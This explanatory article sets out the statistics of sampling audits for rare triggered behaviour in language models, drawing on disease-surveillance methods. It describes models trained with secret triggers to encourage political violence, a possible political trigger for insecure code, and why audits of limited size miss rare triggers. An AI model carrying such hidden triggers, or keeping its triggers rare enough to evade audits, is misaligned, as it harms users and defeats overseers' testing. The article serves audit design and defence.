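# Sampling audits for rare triggered behaviour in AI models: statistical power and lessons from disease surveillance

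## Triggered behaviour, sampling audits and disease surveillance

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes an input such as a question or a document and produces an output. A model has a triggered behaviour if it does something harmful on inputs that meet a particular condition, called the trigger, and behaves normally on the rest. When few inputs meet that condition, a tester can read thousands of outputs and see nothing wrong.

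A sampling audit is one way to look for rare triggered behaviour. The auditor draws inputs from a large collection, runs the model on them, grades the outputs, and uses the results to judge how the model behaves on untested inputs. Veterinary and public health services face a similar problem when they test some of a country's animals or people to find a rare infection or to support a claim that it is absent. Much of their method, but not all of it, applies to AI models.

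### Two kinds of trigger

A trigger can be as simple as a fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a version of the open model Qwen-2.5 to declare its love for a certain politician whenever the input contained the words "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". They also trained models to respond to a situation. If the conversation gave evidence that the user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even where that meant political violence or sabotage. With other users it behaved as an ordinary assistant. Many different conversations can meet this condition without sharing any particular words.

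Researchers trained these behaviours into the model to test audits against a known answer. Triggers might also arise by accident. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes a possible case in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use. The model wrote insecure code in 19% of cases at baseline and in about 27% when its instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Lawfare suspected that CrowdStrike, a security company, had picked out its most striking scenario, and noted that the company thought deliberate training unlikely. Even at face value, the finding is a rise in a rate that was already high. An auditor could not infer the Tibet trigger from one insecure program, and would need to compare rates with and without it. The methods of disease surveillance fit best where the behaviour is absent, or nearly so, without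 the trigger.

Two numbers describe how often a triggered behaviour occurs. The trigger frequency, π, is the share of inputs that meet the trigger condition. It refers to a stated population of inputs, since users with extreme political views will be more common on a chatbot for political debate than on one for tax returns. The firing rate, f, is the probability that the model shows the behaviour when the trigger is present. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, the fixed phrase triggered the behaviour every time after enough training. The situational trigger did so in about 70% of 200 test conversations at each of three model sizes. The rate was only 40 to 50%, on 20 conversations per model, when an automated auditor that knew the whole secret conducted the conversations itself, so the firing rate depends on how the trigger is presented.

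The behaviour can also appear without its trigger. The same models encouraged extreme action in roughly 2% of conversations that resembled the trigger without meeting it. Such leakage helps auditors because more inputs can reveal the behaviour.

Chance affects both which input a model receives and how the model responds to it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argued in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety tests focus mostly on variation in inputs and neglect variation in responses. They gave several models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick the models into answering. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced its single most likely response. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests yielded at least one harmful answer.

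The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that a response sampled from the model shows the behaviour. The firing rate is the average elicitation probability over triggered inputs. A firing rate of 0.7 may mean that every triggered input produces the behaviour 70% of the time, or that 70% of triggered inputs always produce it and the rest never do. An auditor who runs each input once cannot distinguish these cases, but does not need to do so to detect the behaviour.

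### What the auditor does

The auditor first defines the population of inputs that the conclusion should cover, such as every message that users will send to the model next month. Those messages do not exist yet, so the auditor uses a substitute, called the sampling frame, such as last month's logs. The auditor then draws inputs at random from the frame and runs the model on each.

A grader then labels each output as showing the behaviour or not. The grader may be a person, but in large audits it is usually another language model. It can miss the behaviour or flag it where it is absent. Grader sensitivity, Se, is the probability that the grader flags an output that shows the behaviour, and grader specificity, Sp, is the probability that it passes an output that does not. A single accuracy figure does not separate the two kinds of error. Lamerton and Roger checked their automated grader against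 50 hand-labelled conversations and found 90% agreement. All five disagreements were false alarms, so the grader missed no cases in that small sample.

Finally, the auditor decides whether the model has the behaviour. If closer examination confirms a flagged output, it does. If the audit finds nothing, the auditor has to say how strong the evidence of absence is, which depends on how likely the audit was to find the behaviour if it were present.

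### Surveys for freedom from disease

Countries that trade in animals face the same question when they want to show that their herds or wildlife are free of an infection, so that they can export livestock or place conditions on incoming animals. The evidence usually includes a survey in which every test came back negative.

Surveillance for the fox tapeworm, a parasite that causes a serious liver disease in humans, is one example. European Union rules allow countries without the parasite to impose health measures on incoming dogs if they survey their wild animals every year. Rusinà and Zancanaro (2026) reviewed the latest results in *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026*. Finland had tested 492 raccoon dogs and foxes out of an estimated 366,000, and all were negative. The laboratory test had an assumed sensitivity of 0.78, so it would miss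 more than a fifth of infected animals.

The survey had a 97.9% chance of finding the parasite if 1% of the country's animals carried it. At that prevalence, each sampled animal had a 0.78% chance of revealing the parasite (1% times the test's sensitivity of 0.78), so the chance that all 492 would fail to reveal it was about 2%. Norway assumed its test had a sensitivity of only 0.63, so it tested more animals than the rules would otherwise have required. With 505 foxes, its survey as a whole had a sensitivity of 95.9%.

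The word "sensitivity" thus has two meanings. The sensitivity of a test is the probability that an infected animal tests positive, while the sensitivity of a surveillance system is the probability that the system as a whole returns a positive result if the infection is present in the population. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* (Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues, 2024), which assessed that country's testing for the sheep disease scrapie, compares a surveillance system to a diagnostic test whose patient is the entire population. In an AI audit, the grader corresponds to the laboratory test and has sensitivity Se, and the audit corresponds to the surveillance system. Audit sensitivity, or statistical power, is the probability that the audit finds the behaviour if it is present at or above a stated frequency. An audit with a mediocre grader can still have high power if the sample is large,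 but even an excellent grader cannot find the behaviour if the sample never includes the trigger.

The word "confidence" in official documents can mislead newcomers. The *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, the international standard of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), uses it for the sensitivity of the surveillance. A survey with "95% confidence" would detect the infection 95 times in 100 if it were present at the assumed level. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the country is free of the infection.

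### Why "free" means "below a stated prevalence"

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) points out that certainty would require testing every individual with a method that never errs. No such method exists, and testing every fox in Finland is impossible. If only one fox there had carried the tapeworm, a random sample of 492 would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting it.

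A survey therefore needs a design prevalence, a frequency fixed in advance that the survey must be able to detect. The statistician starts from the hypothesis that the infection is present at or above this prevalence and calculates how often a survey of this size would then find nothing. If that would happen only rarely, an all-negative result counts against the hypothesis, and the statistician concludes that the prevalence is below the design prevalence. Stevenson and Sergeant note in *Surveillance System Assessment using epiR*, a guide to software for such calculations, that their field's term "probability of disease freedom" would more correctly be the probability that prevalence is below the design prevalence.

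The design prevalence varies from one disease to another. It is 1% for the fox tapeworm under the rules that Rusinà and Zancanaro applied, and 0.1% for scrapie under the European requirement. The international code for aquatic animals permits up to 2%, according to *Viral haemorrhagic septicaemia virus, infectious haematopoietic necrosis virus*, a 2025 assessment of fish diseases. At a design prevalence of 0.1%, Finland's 492 negative animals would give a survey sensitivity of about 32%, and they would no longer support the claim.

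The comparison between disease surveillance and AI audits is weaker when it comes to choosing a design prevalence. Meletis and colleagues explain that epidemiologists choose a prevalence that the infection would be expected to reach if it were present. Infections spread, and one that stays too rare tends to die out. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a 2026 study of wild polio in Nigeria, looked for a threshold consistent with an end to transmission, but lacked firm evidence for any one number and used a cautious one. A trigger does not spread from one input to the next, so its designer, or an accident of training, can make it arbitrarily rare. Because there is no natural minimum, auditors have to base the design prevalence on a judgement about how much harm would be tolerable. A model that receives a million inputs a day could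 pass an audit with a design prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and still receive its trigger almost a hundred times a day.

Under the WOAH code, evidence of infection at any prevalence normally invalidates a claim to be free of that infection. Similarly, one confirmed harmful output shows that a model has the behaviour, however rare the trigger may be.

### The chain behind a detection

For one graded output to reveal a triggered behaviour, three things have to happen in order. The auditor must draw an input that meets the trigger condition, the model must show the behaviour on it, and the grader must notice. The probability of a detection from one output is the product:

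P(detection) = π · f · Se

Di Piazza and colleagues used the same arithmetic for scrapie. They drew an animal's possible histories as a branching tree, multiplied the probabilities along each branch, and added the results for the branches that end in a positive test.

| Symbol | Sampling audit | Disease survey |
|---|---|---|
| π | The auditor draws a triggered input | The survey team samples an infected animal |
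| f | The model shows the behaviour | The infection has reached a stage at which a test can find it |
| Se | The grader flags the output | The test comes back positive |

Scrapie shows why the middle link needs its own symbol. In the best-studied sheep, the abnormal protein that marks the disease does not become detectable in the brain until seven to ten months after infection. Before then, even a perfect test of an infected animal's brain will be negative. Veterinary sensitivity figures often combine this link with the last one. The approved scrapie tests found at least 99.6% of positive samples in laboratory trials, but in studies of infected goat herds their sensitivity was between 47% and 64%, partly because early infection occupies only a small area of the brainstem. Similarly, a grader can miss more than its measured Se implies if its developers measured Se on blatant examples and the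 triggered outputs are subtle. The formula holds only if Se is the grader's sensitivity to the outputs that the trigger produces.

Repeating a test immediately can help in an AI audit, but not when an animal's disease is at an undetectable stage. The animal will keep testing negative until the disease advances. A model's responses vary at random, so a model that gave a harmless answer to a triggered input may give a harmful one when the same input is run again.

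### A running example

Suppose a model has a trigger frequency of π = 1 in 10,000 and a firing rate of f = 0.7, and the grader has Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.999. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a particular system, but the trigger frequency is realistic for a certain kind of user or situation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.01% of messages (1 in 10,000) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The firing rate matches the 70% that Lamerton and Roger measured for their situational trigger. The grader's values are assumptions.

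In a million inputs from this population, about 100 meet the trigger condition. The model shows the harmful behaviour on about 70 of them, and the grader flags about 63. The probability of detecting the behaviour in a single graded output is therefore 0.0001 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.000063, or roughly 1 in 16,000. An audit of 10,000 outputs is slightly more likely to miss the behaviour than to find it. The grader would also flag about 1,000 harmless outputs in the million, so an unchecked flag is weak evidence of the behaviour.

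In practice, an auditor does not know π and uses the design prevalence instead. The same calculation then gives the probability that the audit will succeed if the trigger is exactly as common as the design prevalence. For this model, even a grader with Se = 1 would raise the probability per output only from 0.000063 to 0.00007. If the behaviour also fired every time the trigger appeared, the probability would be 0.0001, which is the trigger frequency. Any larger gain in the audit's chance of success has to come from a bigger sample or from inputs among which the trigger is more common.

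## How many inputs to sample

An audit's sample size depends mainly on its design prevalence. A design prevalence ten times lower requires a sample about ten times larger, so the auditor has to choose the design prevalence first.

### Choosing the design prevalence

Surveillance for bovine brucellosis, a bacterial infection that makes cows abort and can pass to people, shows how to base the number on consequences. European Union rules (EUR-Lex) allow a country to claim that its cattle are free of brucellosis only if at least 99.8% of its herds have kept disease-free status for three years, among other conditions. For the next two years, annual surveys must be able to detect the infection with 95% confidence if it is present in 0.2% of herds or 0.1% of cattle.

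*Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* (Hénaux and Calavas, 2017) assessed France's surveillance system, which covered about 185,000 herds, so the 0.2% limit would have been 370 infected herds. A country that reaches this limit loses its disease-free status and faces restrictions on moving and selling cattle, in addition to the cost of controlling the outbreak. To leave a safety margin, Hénaux and Calavas calculated the system's sensitivity at design prevalences of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.02%, and they also reported results for 0.01%. These are infection levels chosen for the calculation, not estimates of how much brucellosis France has. France tested every herd each year, investigated reported abortions and tested some purchased animals, at an estimated €14.9 million a year. The estimated sensitivity was over 98% at 0.02% (37 herds)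 and 91% at 0.01% (18 or 19 herds).

Where no law sets a limit, the statistician can ask whether a finding would change anyone's decision. Mayor, Ishengoma and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling for malaria molecular surveillance*, apply this test to mutations that make malaria parasites partly resistant to artemisinin, the basis of the front-line drugs. If a health programme would not change its treatments after learning that 0.1% of parasites carried a mutation, its survey doesn't need the power to detect that prevalence. At the other extreme, a prevalence of 20% would probably already have caused noticeable treatment failures.

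An AI company can reason in the same way from the number of messages its model receives. At a billion messages a day, a trigger frequency of one in a million means 1,000 triggered messages a day. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University. A company might tolerate 1,000 unwanted product recommendations a day but not 1,000 cases of encouragement to violence, so each behaviour needs its own design prevalence. The French safety margin also applies here. If a company would withdraw a model over a trigger frequency of one in a million, its audit should be able to detect a lower frequency.

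### The chance of at least one detection

A single graded output reveals the behaviour with probability π · f · Se and fails to do so with probability 1 − π · f · Se. If the auditor draws the inputs independently, the chance that all n outputs fail is that number multiplied by itself n times. The audit succeeds in every other case:

Audit sensitivity = 1 − (1 − π · f · Se)^n

To find the sample size for a chosen confidence C, such as 0.95, the auditor sets the audit sensitivity equal to C and solves for n:

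n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − π · f · Se)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is rounded up to a whole number. When π · f · Se is small, ln(1 − π · f · Se) is very close to −π · f · Se. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, the sample size for 95% confidence is about 3 / (π · f · Se).

Mayor and colleagues use the same formula for malaria. To have an 80% chance of finding a mutation carried by 1% of parasites, a survey needs ln(0.2) / ln(0.99) = 160.1 samples, rounded up to 161. With only 50 samples, the chance would be 39%. They also advise allowing for samples that produce no usable result. If 80% of samples can be sequenced, the survey team should divide the calculated number by 0.8. An AI auditor should make the same adjustment for requests that time out and outputs that the grader cannot process.

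The table gives sample sizes for 95% confidence. The third column assumes that the trigger always fires and the grader never misses. The last column uses the running example's firing rate of 0.7 and grader sensitivity of 0.9.

| Trigger frequency | Triggered messages per day, out of a billion | Inputs needed, f = 1 and Se = 1 | Inputs needed, f = 0.7 and Se = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 299 | 475 |
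| 0.1% | 1 million | 2,995 | 4,754 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 29,956 | 47,550 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 3 million | about 4.8 million |

The running example, with a trigger frequency of 0.01%, therefore needs about 47,600 inputs. The imperfect firing rate and grader add 59% to the sample in every row, and each tenfold fall in trigger frequency multiplies it by ten. This scaling assumes perfect specificity, which in practice means someone checks every flag and dismisses the false alarms. If nobody can tell false alarms from real cases, the sample has to grow more than tenfold for each tenfold fall in trigger frequency.

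If 1 in 10,000 inputs triggers a behaviour, an audit needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that the average wait for the first triggered input is 1/π, where π is the proportion of inputs that are triggered. Here that average is 10,000 inputs, but the wait varies widely, and 37% of samples of that size would contain no triggered input. The paper also derives stricter limits for triggers designed to escape testing.

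A company can also choose the sample size based on how much harm it would tolerate. Suppose a model receives T messages a day and the company wants to detect any behaviour that would occur at least H times a day. A behaviour at that threshold occurs in a share H/T of outputs, so H/T replaces π · f in the formula and the sample size is about 3T / (H · Se). With a perfect grader, the company needs to sample 0.3% of a day's messages to detect a behaviour that occurs 1,000 times a day, and three full days' messages to detect one that occurs once a day. The latter is 30,000 inputs for a service with 10,000 messages a day and three billion for a service with a billion.

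Raising the confidence takes comparatively few extra inputs. Doubling the sample squares the chance of missing the behaviour, so a 5% chance would fall to 0.25%.

The 95% standard is a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) instead derives a standard from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the two are equally likely. A clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. If a safe model never shows the behaviour, the audit can have at most a 1% chance of missing it in an unsafe one. When the unsafe model shows the behaviour on 0.1% of inputs, that takes 4,603 inputs, compared with 2,995 for the 95% standard. Kaur's calculation allows the safe model to show the behaviour half as often as the unsafe one,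 which raises the number to 9,204.

### Power at a fixed sample size

The budget often fixes the sample size n, so the auditor needs to know which triggers a sample of that size could find. The useful quantity is n · π, the expected number of triggered inputs in the sample. The next table shows the chance of detection for 10,000 inputs, again assuming that the trigger always fires and grading is free of errors.

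| Trigger frequency | Expected triggered inputs (n · π) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 3,333 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

When n · π, the expected number of triggered inputs in the sample, is well below 1, the chance of detection is almost equal to it, so doubling either the sample size or the trigger frequency nearly doubles that chance. The gains shrink as n · π approaches 1, because some samples contain two or three triggered inputs while others still contain none. Past 3, increasing n · π adds little. If firing and grading are imperfect, the same relationship holds with n · π · f · Se in place of n · π. In the running example, this product is 0.63 for 10,000 inputs, which gives a 47% chance of detection.

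An audit's power rises from 5% to 95% over a fairly narrow range, as the trigger becomes about 60 times more common. An audit of 10,000 inputs is nearly certain to find a trigger that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, but would almost certainly miss one that occurs once in a million. Readers learn little from the number of inputs tested unless they also know the trigger frequency that the audit could detect.

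Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of test questions for AI models. If a model gives harmful outputs at a rate of 1%, AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, has a 0.5% chance of finding none. At a rate of 0.1% the chance is 59%, and at 0.01% it is 95%. Even the largest set, with 2,100 questions, would miss a 0.01% rate 81% of the time. These figures show that test sets of this size cannot rule out rare behaviour, but they do not measure the safety of any model, because Kaur assumed the rates.

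### The rule of three

If an audit finds no events, the same equation can be solved for the rate instead of the sample size. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a sample of n inputs would have a 5% chance of containing no events. At any higher rate, that chance would be smaller. The bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

The rule comes from medical statistics. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In one example from that article, an established contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is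 twelve times the risk of the old agent. The old agent would also cause no serious reactions in 78% of groups of 167 patients.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. They advised using it for more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with an exact bound of 9.5%, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows.

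For an AI audit, 10,000 clean outputs give an upper bound of 0.03%. This bound applies to the product π · f · Se, so the auditor has to divide it by f and Se to bound the trigger frequency π. With a firing rate of 0.7 and a grader sensitivity of 0.9, the trigger could still be present in 0.048% of inputs, or about 1 in 2,100, compared with 1 in 3,333 without the division.

The upper bound of 3/n applies at the 95% confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how many records in a large collection match a description. The tool uses the 90% level, where the bound is 2.3/n. When a sample contains no matches, it reports an estimate of zero and an upper limit, so that an interface can show "fewer than" that limit. Audit reports could use the same wording instead of "none found".

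An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler and colleagues describe how one author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. If that bound were the actual rate, the chance that she had the disorder would be below 2%. The researchers' best estimate of the rate, which combined the test record with expert opinion, was 1 in 14,000, and it gave a chance of about 5%. Using the upper bound seemed cautious, but it made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, a company that multiplies the upper bound from a clean audit by its daily traffic gets a ceiling on the number of incidents, which may be far above the number it should expect.

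### When the collection of inputs is small

The detection formula assumes an unlimited collection. In a small collection, each clean item the auditor removes makes the triggered items a larger share of what remains, which raises the chance of finding one. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement, accounts for this. In an example from Stevenson and Sergeant, a survey needs 66 dairy herds to detect brucellosis at a design prevalence of 5% with a test sensitivity of 0.9. If the region has only 500 herds, 63 are enough.

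Mayor and colleagues suggest considering a correction when the population is less than ten times the sample. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2025) describes software that makes this correction easy to apply. The software provides exact calculations for small and large populations and can allow for uncertainty about the test's accuracy.

Audits of prompts seldom need the finite population correction. A sample of 30,000 from a log of ten million messages is only 0.3% of the log, so the correction would barely change the result. More importantly, the auditor usually wants to draw a conclusion about future messages, which have no fixed number. Even testing the whole log would leave next month's messages untested. Ignoring the correction is also safe, because it slightly understates the audit's power.

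The hypergeometric calculation matters when the inputs are a short, closed list. Suppose a company's model only receives requests from a standard list of 2,000, two of which contain a trigger. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the two, the ordinary formula gives a sample of 2,995, which is more than the list contains, while the hypergeometric calculation gives 1,553. The company might as well test all 2,000, although a single run of each could still miss the behaviour if the model answered harmlessly.

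### Prompts that come in clusters

The weakest assumption in the calculation is usually that the sampled prompts are independent. Auditors often produce a large set of prompts by writing a few templates and filling in different names, places or tasks. If one version of a template lacks the trigger, the others probably lack it too, so each additional version provides less information than an unrelated prompt would.

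Survey statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two outputs from the same template are no more alike than two outputs from different templates, and 1 if all outputs from a template give the same result. With m prompts per template, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator is called the design effect. For 10,000 prompts made from 100 templates, m is 100. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and the effective sample size is about 917. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.33% instead of 0.03%. The table shows how the effective size of the same 10,000 prompts varies.

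| Templates × prompts per template | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 9,174 | 5,263 | 1,000 |
| 100 × 100 | 5,025 | 917 | 100 |
| 10 × 1,000 | 910 | 99 | 10 |

Adding more versions of the same templates soon stops helping. With 100 templates and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000. Mayor and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated how many samples a malaria survey would need to estimate a prevalence of 30% to within five percentage points. The survey would need 39 samples from each of ten clinics, or 390 in total, but 831 from each clinic if there were only two. No number of samples from a single clinic would be enough, even though they assumed a ρ of only 0.005.

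The effective sample size is only a rough guide to the chance of detection. As Kaur points out, the design effect describes how clustering changes the variance of an estimate, but the probability of seeing no events depends on more than the variance. A beta-binomial model, in which each template's rate of harmful outputs is drawn from a beta distribution, is more exact. For the 100 templates with a ρ of 0.1 and an overall trigger frequency of 0.1%, the effective sample size suggests a 60% chance of detection, while the beta-binomial model gives about 90%. The model's figure is higher because 100 versions are usually enough to expose a template in which even a few percent of the versions contain the trigger. The same number of independent prompts would have given over 99.99%.

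In the worst case, the trigger is shared by every version of a template, such as the subject of the request or a fixed phrase. If one template in 1,000 contains the trigger, an audit with 100 templates has a 9.5% chance of including at least one such template, whether it generates two versions of each or 10,000. Extra versions give the model more opportunities to show the behaviour only if the audit includes a template with the trigger. For a 95% chance of including one, the auditor would need 2,995 templates.

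A clean audit cannot show which of these cases applies. Every output has the same label, so there is no variation from which to estimate ρ. Mayor and colleagues recommend taking ρ from earlier studies or expert knowledge because pilot studies are often too small to measure it, but auditors looking for an unknown trigger will rarely have a relevant earlier study. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count templates instead of prompts.

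Several responses to one prompt form a cluster, as prompts from one template do, because the prompt either contains the trigger or does not. Kaur gives an example from the published safety report for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in total, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. This supports an estimate of the share of prompts that can produce a bad response, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The count doesn't show the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users would experience. Kaur also argues that an expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has carried out one trial, not 100. A second independent trial would require a different person to start again without seeing the first expert's work.

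### Sampling herds, then animals

Infected animals tend to cluster in the same herds, so veterinary surveys usually use two-stage sampling. The survey team first selects herds, then animals within each one. This requires two design prevalences, one for the share of herds that are infected and one for the share of animals infected within an infected herd.

Stevenson and Sergeant work through an example with 20,000 herds, a design prevalence of 0.5% of herds and 5% of the animals in an infected herd, and a test sensitivity of 0.9. Assuming that testing detects 90% of the infected herds sampled, the survey needs 656 herds for a 95% chance of identifying an infected one. Testing 66 animals per herd gives a 95% chance of detecting the infection in an infected herd, and brings the total to about 43,300 animals.

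If the herds are all the same size, those design prevalences imply that 0.025% of all animals are infected. A simple random sample would need only about 13,300 animals to detect that with 95% confidence, less than a third as many as two-stage sampling. But the animals would be scattered over nearly 10,000 herds, and visiting a farm costs far more than testing another animal once the vet is there. Two-stage sampling requires more tests but fewer visits.

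An auditor with a log of real messages can draw a message from a new user as easily as another from a user already in the sample, so it is better to take one message from each of many users. This matters most for triggers that depend on who the user is, like the political views in Lamerton and Roger's experiments, because one person's messages tend to all meet the condition or all fail to. The veterinary trade-off applies when each new cluster takes a lot of work to add, as a new farm does. If an expert has to spend a day building a realistic simulated workplace for the model to act in, running several tasks in each one may be the best use of the budget.

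Some surveys have more than two levels. Beemer, Remmenga and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the value of PCR assays in oral fluid samples*, considered checking American pigs for African swine fever and two other diseases by testing oral fluid from ropes hung in their pens for them to chew. They set design prevalences of 2% of farms, 33% of the barns on an infected farm and 20% of the pens in an infected barn. They noted that sampling fewer pens on more farms could preserve the ability to detect infection in 2% of farms, but only if more of the pens on an infected farm were affected. An audit of users, conversations and messages involves the same choice. A design prevalence of "0.1% of messages" could mean that one user in 1,000 triggers the behaviour in every message, or that every user triggers it once in 1,000 messages. A sample of 3,000 messages, each from a different user, would have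 about a 95% chance of detecting either pattern. If the messages all came from 30 users, the chance would still be about 95% for the second pattern but only 3% for the first.

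## Which inputs to sample from

The sample sizes above assume that the trigger is as common in the sampling frame as it will be in use. That assumption often fails, because trigger frequency differs between populations of inputs. A trigger can be common among one group of users but absent from a test set, and an audit that samples from that test set cannot include it, even with 50,000 inputs.

A harmless habit of ChatGPT shows how uneven the distribution can be. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in answers mentioning goblins to the training of "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it. If an auditor had tested only the default personality, the trigger frequency in the sample would have been zero. The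 trigger frequency in real use also fell to zero when OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026.

During training, mentions of goblins also rose without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as with them. An audit of the default personality could therefore still have found the habit, though it would have appeared much less often.

### Inputs missing from the frame

A clean result is evidence only about the kinds of input in the sampling frame. Suppose an auditor can sample from only 80% of a service's traffic. After 10,000 clean outputs, the rule of three puts the rate of harmful outputs in that 80% below 0.03%. Every message in the other 20% could trigger the behaviour, so the upper bound for the whole service is just over 20%. A million clean outputs would barely change it. To get a tighter bound, the auditor has to assume that the two parts are alike. Polio surveillance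 has the same gap in areas that health workers cannot reach.

A trigger can also be rarer or more common in the frame than in real use. Epidemiologists face this problem when they track virus variants. They can sequence a sample only if an infected person takes a test, the test comes back positive and the sample contains enough virus. If a variant causes more severe symptoms, more of the people who catch it will get tested, and its share of the samples will exceed its share of the infections.

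Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, combine these steps into a coefficient of detection, C. It is the probability that an infection with a given variant yields a sample good enough to sequence:

C = testing rate × test sensitivity × probability that a positive sample is good enough

The bias depends only on the ratio between the variant's coefficient and that of the other infections, so any factor that is the same for both cancels out. In their worked example, a new variant causes 2% of infections and produces more virus in each patient. The test detects 97.5% of its infections and 80% of the positive samples are good enough to sequence, compared with 95% and 60% for other variants. With equal testing rates, the coefficients are in the ratio 0.78 to 0.57. The variant's share of the usable samples is then

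0.02 / (0.02 + (0.57 / 0.78) × 0.98) = 2.7%

The bias makes detection easier. A survey needs 109 sequences for a 95% chance of finding the variant, compared with 149 if the samples were representative. But a health service using the biased samples to estimate the variant's share would overestimate it by more than a third. Wohl and colleagues correct the estimate using odds, which are the variant's share divided by the combined share of all other variants. The observed odds here are about 0.0279. Multiplying them by the inverse ratio, 0.57 / 0.78, gives 0.0204, which converts back to a share of 2%. Sequencing every available sample would not remove the bias, because it arises before anyone chooses which samples to sequence.

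The same arithmetic applies to a log of messages. In the running example, 1 in 10,000 messages contains the trigger. Suppose the people who send those messages are half as likely as other users to let the company analyse their conversations. The trigger then appears in 1 in 20,000 logged messages, and the audit needs about 95,000 inputs instead of 47,600. A clean audit's upper bound on the trigger frequency in real use also doubles.

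The correction is harder to use in an AI audit. Epidemiologists can often estimate the ratio because they know something about the variant and the test. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know who sends it, so they can only calculate how strong the conclusion would be under several assumed ratios. If triggered messages never enter the log, the ratio is zero and no correction is possible.

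### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a frame resemble future use is to take it from recent use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested a method they call deployment simulation. They drew user messages at random from conversations with a model already in service. They kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the "prefix") and deleted the rest. A model that OpenAI was considering for release then wrote the next response. Automated graders checked the new responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit looked for new ones. After a release, the researchers could run the same graders on real traffic to see how accurately the simulation had forecast misbehaviour.

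The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories, some of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and others of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release and revised them afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The comparisons for the earlier models were retrospective.

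Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation's forecasts with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real messages that had previously led models to misbehave. Among forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). The gap was smaller when smaller changes were included, with deployment simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

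Extremist content accounted for three of the six large changes that the challenging prompts missed. Those prompts had made older models fail, but the ones about extremist content produced a rate of 0.0% for all four models, while the rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 responses to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

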